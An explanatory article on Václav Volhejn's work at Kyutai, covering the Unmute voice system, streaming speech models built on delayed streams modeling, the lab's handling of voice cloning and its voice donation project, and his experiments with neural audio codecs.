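The version of Kyutai STT in Unmute transcribes each word half a second after the user says it. Kyutai shortens this delay for the last words with what it calls the "flush trick". Once the user seems to have finished, Unmute has the server process the remaining half second of audio at full speed, about four times faster than people speak, which takes about 125 milliseconds.

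Kyutai TTS starts speaking while the LLM is still generating text. Kyutai reports a latency of 220 milliseconds from the first piece of text to the first sound, or 350 milliseconds on Unmute's servers, where one graphics card handles up to 32 requests at once. The model also outputs the time at which it pronounces each word, so if the user interrupts, Unmute can determine how much of the answer it has already spoken.

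Kyutai's credits for Unmute and the two speech models list nine people in roughly alphabetical order, without roles. The same nine wrote the research paper on the models. Volhejn is fourth in its author list, and the paper marks only Neil Zeghidour and Alexandre Défossez as equal contributors. On GitHub, Volhejn lists Unmute and an article on audio codecs as his work at Kyutai. This may mean he did more on Unmute than on the models, but the evidence is weak, and he also features the models' code on his profile.

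### Delayed streams modeling

Both speech models use delayed streams modeling, a method that Kyutai developed from its 2024 voice model, Moshi. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works.

Sound and text first have to be aligned in time. Kyutai's neural audio codec, Mimi, is a network that compresses sound into tokens and turns tokens back into sound. It produces 12.5 frames of tokens per second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. Text has no timing of its own, so the team used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to find when each word in the training recordings begins. They then placed the words on the same grid of frames as the sound. A word that begins 2 seconds into a recording goes at frame 25. A special token there marks the start of the word, the word's own tokens fill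 the next few frames, and padding tokens fill the rest until the next word begins.

The text and the sound are now two parallel streams of the same length, and the team shifts one of them later in time. Delaying the text gives a transcription model. When it has to output the text for frame t, it has already received the sound up to frame t + τ, where τ is the delay. With X for the sound and Y for the text, the model estimates

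P(Yₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₊τ, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

Delaying the sound instead gives a speech synthesizer, because the model then receives each word before it has to pronounce it.

Zeghidour and colleagues use a sequence of coin flips to show why the delay matters. At each step, the model must output 1 if the current flip differs from the next one, and 0 otherwise. It can only guess without a delay, but with a delay of one step it has seen both flips and can always be right. In speech, a name may stay ambiguous until much later in a conversation, so a longer delay improves the transcript but never removes every error.

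The team trained a transcription model on random delays between 0.25 and 4 seconds and gave it the delay as an input each time, so developers can set the delay when they use the model. It did better than models trained for a single fixed delay.

Speech synthesis has an extra difficulty because new text comes without any timing, whereas the text used in training has padding in the right places. The team therefore trained the model to predict when it is ready for another word. The program feeds it padding until then, followed by the tokens of the next word. The model also receives a second copy of the text that runs two words ahead, which helps it decide where to pause. The sound lags the text by 16 frames, or 1.28 seconds of speech, but a listener doesn't have to wait that long because the model can run through those frames much faster than real time.

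With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the larger transcription model got 6.4 percent of words wrong on average across eight English test sets. The best rival streaming system, a version of Nvidia's Parakeet, got 7.0 percent wrong. Zeghidour and colleagues compare their result with a best score of 6.1 percent for models that need the whole recording in advance, but their table includes one at 5.6 percent. The model was first trained on transcripts generated by Whisper. Before it was trained on any human transcripts, its error rate was 7.1 percent, against 8.1 percent for the version of Whisper that generated the training transcripts.

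The clearest advantage is throughput. Every stream moves forward one frame at a time, so a graphics card can process many of them together. One H100 card can transcribe 400 live streams at once, about 100 times the throughput of Whisper-Streaming, an adaptation of Whisper that repeatedly reprocesses the last few seconds of sound.

The results for speech synthesis are more mixed. Kyutai TTS mispronounced or skipped fewer words than the open models in the comparison, with an error rate of 1.72 percent on long English texts, against 1.95 percent for Chatterbox. The paper claims the lowest error rate overall, but on a smaller English sample ElevenLabs' commercial Multilingual v2 did better, with 2.01 percent against Kyutai's 2.35. Listeners rated the quality of Kyutai's English speech at 54.8 out of 100, below Chatterbox at 67.7 and Multilingual v2 at 59.7. Kyutai did well at imitating a given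 voice, scoring 76 percent on an automatic measure of similarity to the original speaker on the smaller sample, against 56 percent for Multilingual v2.

Later transcription research has built on the method. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) adapts the training recipe to other data. One of its several changes is to count the delay from the end of each word instead of the beginning, so the model never has to write a word that the speaker is still saying. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) notes that the original is inefficient because it calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary at every frame, even when it is only waiting.

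### Voice cloning and donated voices

Kyutai TTS copies a voice from a 10-second recording. A separate network, the speaker encoder, turns the recording into numbers that describe the voice, and the main model uses them to imitate it. Anyone with both networks could make the system speak in a stranger's voice. In May 2025, Kyutai (2025) promised access to voice cloning "in a controlled way". When it released the model in July, it kept the speaker encoder private and offered a collection of ready-made voices instead. The lab said it wanted to ensure that people's voices are cloned only with their consent.

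The team also adjusted the public model so that it would work only with voice descriptions from the private encoder. Watermarks, inaudible marks that identify generated speech, seemed an unreliable alternative. Users of an open model can switch them off, and Zeghidour and colleagues found that passing marked speech through Mimi once removed most or all of the common watermarks. In their paper, they name fraudulent impersonation as a risk and say they withheld the encoder because existing safeguards are limited.

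It is doubtful how much Kyutai's restriction protected anyone, because fraudsters could already imitate a speaker from a sample using any of the four open models the team used for comparison. The restriction did keep a particularly good voice-imitation tool from the public.

The lab also collected voice recordings from volunteers through the Unmute Voice Donation Project, which ran from June 2025 to February 2026. The project received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed verification. Kyutai published them under CC0, a license that lets anyone reuse a recording for any purpose. Kyutai asks academics to cite the project with Volhejn as the only author, which suggests that he led it. Two of the donated voices, "javert" and "marius", are standard voices in Kyutai's next speech model.

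That model, Pocket TTS, came out on January 13, 2026, and can clone a voice from any recording. Five seconds of audio are enough, according to *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026). The model has only 100 million parameters and runs about six times faster than real time on a laptop processor. Kyutai now relies on rules instead of a technical barrier to limit cloning. It required users to log in and accept conditions before downloading the model from Hugging Face, and its terms forbid cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent. Someone who ignores the terms can still clone any voice, and Kyutai can't see this because the model runs on the user's own computer.

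Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* page lists Volhejn fourth of six authors and marks three others as equal contributors. The decisions to withhold cloning in 2025 and to release it in 2026 cannot be attributed to him personally. His only known public statement on AI risk, safety or governance is the jointly written paragraph on impersonation.

### The article on neural audio codecs

Volhejn's longest piece of writing from Kyutai is his October 21, 2025 article on how to get sound into and out of an LLM. He is its only named author, and it describes experiments he ran himself. He began by asking why a language model can't continue a recording as well as it can continue a text.

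Speech is a much longer sequence as audio than as text. A 16 kHz recording contains 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second, while a speaker says only a few words in that time. Volhejn first treated every sample as a token, rounding each to one of 256 values, and trained a 151-million-parameter model on 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The model babbled without producing a recognizable word, and took half an hour to generate ten seconds of sound on an H100. It could use only 2,048 tokens at a time, or 0.128 seconds of sound, which is shorter than one word.

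A codec makes the sequence shorter. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, or list of numbers. Quantization replaces that vector with the nearest of a fixed set of vectors, called centers, and the number of that center becomes the token. A decoder then turns the centers back into sound. Quantization makes the encoder hard to train, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the chosen center the same and so doesn't show which direction would be an improvement. "We'll fix this problem by pretending it doesn't exist," Volhejn writes. The training program passes the error signal back to the encoder as if the vector had not been replaced. An added penalty keeps the vectors near their centers, so this approximation stays roughly accurate.

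More centers give better sound, but a million would need too much memory and computation. Residual vector quantization avoids this by working in levels. The first set of centers gives a rough match, and the second encodes the residual, which is the remaining error. Two sets of 1,024 centers can represent about a million combinations (1,024 × 1,024), while the codec stores only 2,048 centers. Further levels refine the match in the same way.

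The price is that each frame now needs one token per level. Volhejn laid these tokens out in a single sequence, so the number of levels determines how much sound fits into the model's 2,048 tokens:

| Representation | Frames per second | Tokens per second | Sound in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples at 16 kHz | – | 16,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| Volhejn's codec, 8 levels | 125 | 1,000 | 2 seconds |
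| Mimi, 32 levels | 12.5 | 400 | 5 seconds |
| Mimi, 8 levels | 12.5 | 100 | 20 seconds |

He trained the same language model architecture on 10,000 hours of audiobooks encoded with each of these codecs. With his own deliberately simple codec, the generated speech had the intonation of someone reading a book but sounded like "somebody speaking behind a curtain". Mimi made the speech clear enough to transcribe, though many of the words were made up.

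In that first test with Mimi, he had left out its first level, which holds semantic tokens. Kyutai trained this level to imitate WavLM, a network that extracts information about the content of speech, while the other levels record how the speech sounds. To demonstrate the difference, Volhejn kept the semantic tokens of a recording and had a language model generate the rest. The new recordings had the same words in different voices.

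Adding the semantic tokens to the training data raised the share of real words. Reducing Mimi from 32 levels to 8 helped further but lowered the sound quality somewhat. When Volhejn gave this model two lines of a poem, it continued with verse, followed by "end of poem" and the public-domain notice it had learned from the audiobooks.

Volhejn judged these models by listening to a few samples and didn't count errors, which is reasonable for differences this large. He thinks 8 levels worked better than 32 because semantic tokens then made up one token in 8 instead of one in 32, and so carried more weight in training. But the improvement could also have come from the model taking in four times as much sound at once, and his experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

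### Do speech models rely too much on text?

In the article, Volhejn also argues that voice systems still depend on text for most of their abilities. Many, including Unmute, put speech recognition and synthesis around a text LLM. He considers this fine for many purposes, but the LLM never receives the speaker's tone, so it can't detect frustration or sarcasm. He also tested several models that process sound directly by asking them in a high-pitched voice whether his voice was high or low. They couldn't tell him, although such models ought to be better at this.

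He gives Moshi, a model from his own lab, as an example. Moshi generates a stream of text alongside its speech, and removing the text makes it much worse, so most of the reasoning seems to happen in the text. He suggests that such models train on too much synthetic speech, or that tone of voice hardly helps them predict what comes next.

Research from 2026 supports part of this. *Voice of Reason*, a study in Kyutai's *Papers*, notes that speech models have lagged behind text models in mathematics. The study used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to raise the speech model GLM-4-Voice's score to 74.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This was a record for models that work directly with speech, but strong text models solve nearly all of these problems. Another project, MoshiRAG, lets Moshi pass difficult questions to outside sources such as a text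 LLM while it starts to answer. This makes Moshi more accurate by increasing its reliance on text.

Neither project tested whether a model can detect how someone is speaking, which was Volhejn's more specific complaint. A third Kyutai study came closer by rewarding Moshi and a similar model for handling pauses, interruptions and changes of speaker well. Both models improved. Ordinary training had not directly rewarded these skills, which fits his suggestion that models ignore whatever doesn't help them predict the next token. The improvement also suggests that the weakness is partly due to training and could shrink. All three studies come from his own lab, and they use openly available models, so they provide little evidence about the best commercial voice systems.

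Volhejn's other explanatory projects are smaller. He makes animations for Polylog, a YouTube channel he runs with others, including one for a video on solving a Rubik's Cube by searching from both ends at once. He has built an interactive website and a software library that turn speech into sine waves, and maps that show travel time instead of distance.
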